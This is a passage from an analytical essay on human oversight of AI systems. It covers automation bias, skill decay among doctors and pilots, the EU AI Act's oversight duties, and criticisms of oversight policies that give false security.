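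The evidence for practice is better, and includes the link the airline studies found between recent practice and manual flying. Gan and Gan also cite a review of medical education in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. But they report that training has not prevented automation bias, even among experts, so an organisation needs other measures for that.

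The Polish and Japanese doctors in the colonoscopy studies alternated between working with and without AI, much as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, so the studies provide an unplanned test of rotation. Unaided detection fell only in Poland. Neither study included a comparison group that used AI all the time, so rotation might have prevented a larger loss. But the Polish result suggests that rotation alone may not be enough to maintain skill.

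Any of these measures can fail if the organisation treats it as optional, as AccComp did with its training, or discourages it, as flight-data monitoring may discourage hand-flying. A company that doubles each reviewer's workload and also asks for slower, more careful approvals probably won't get both.

### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Gan and Gan summarise it, Article 14 requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes staying aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

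These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

The Act requires overseers to be competent but, according to Gan and Gan, does not specify how they are to stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how to verify that they could manage while the AI is unavailable. A hospital could therefore assign oversight to a doctor with twenty years' experience and never test her with the system switched off. She might be fully competent, but the hospital would be relying on skill she acquired before the AI arrived. When she retired, her successor may have learned the work with AI.

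*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three meanings of effective oversight, each more demanding than the last. An overseer may be able to take over when the system fails, detect its errors while it runs, or work with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. Each ability needs a different test, so a regulator that wanted to make the competence duty measurable would have to specify which one it meant.

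### When oversight rules give false security

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and concluded that people largely cannot do the oversight these policies require. As Margondai and colleagues summarise his argument, the policies can then do harm by legitimising flawed systems and creating a false sense of security. A government agency may buy an unreliable algorithm it might otherwise have rejected because an official will review each decision, but that review doesn't reduce the risk if the official cannot catch the errors.

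An experiment described by Margondai and colleagues gives this objection some support. Radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from about 80% to between 20% and 45%. The effect was smaller among more experienced radiologists, but still present. The procedure for unreliable airspeed gave similar false reassurance before the Air France 447 crash.

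Gaube and colleagues share part of this concern, warning that poorly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. They still regard human oversight as an important safeguard if organisations design it properly and combine it with other safeguards.

Margondai and colleagues suggest that regulators set performance standards, such as the share of errors that people and the system must detect together, instead of only requiring a person to be present. This would answer much of Green's objection, because an organisation could no longer count an ineffective overseer as a safeguard. But the tests might confirm that nobody can do the job well enough. The organisation would then have to find another safeguard or stop using the system, and a regulator would have to be willing to enforce that. Performance standards would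 also have the same weakness as seeded errors, since people could pass the test and still miss a kind of fault that nobody had planted.

### Letting some skills lapse

Practice takes time, and an organisation cannot preserve every skill that its software replaces. Margondai and colleagues advise people to schedule unassisted practice in any skill they intend to keep, which means they must decide what to keep. They also describe an analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was largest where the AI was better than the person. Most of these experiments used older and simpler systems, but they suggest that having a person check a machine that outperforms them can make decisions worse.

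Some evidence also suggests that tools need not erode skill. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. But these students still had to decide which calculation to do, and an automated review may take over that kind of judgement too.

The reserve calculation can help decide which skills to keep. In the Gan and Gan model, the required human reserve falls to zero when the remaining checks can meet the target without it. The lift office could let its engineers forget how to calculate cable loads by hand if a second, independently built program can do it whenever the first one fails. It should be slower to give up the ability to recognise an unsafe design, unless it has another way to catch one in time.

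Even an office with excellent backup software needs someone who can work out the right answers for its tests. If the office used the checking program to decide which test files were faulty, the program would always score perfectly. A few engineers could do this work for the whole office, so most of their colleagues would not need to keep the skill. The few who did it would need regular practice, and the office would have to train their successors before they retired.
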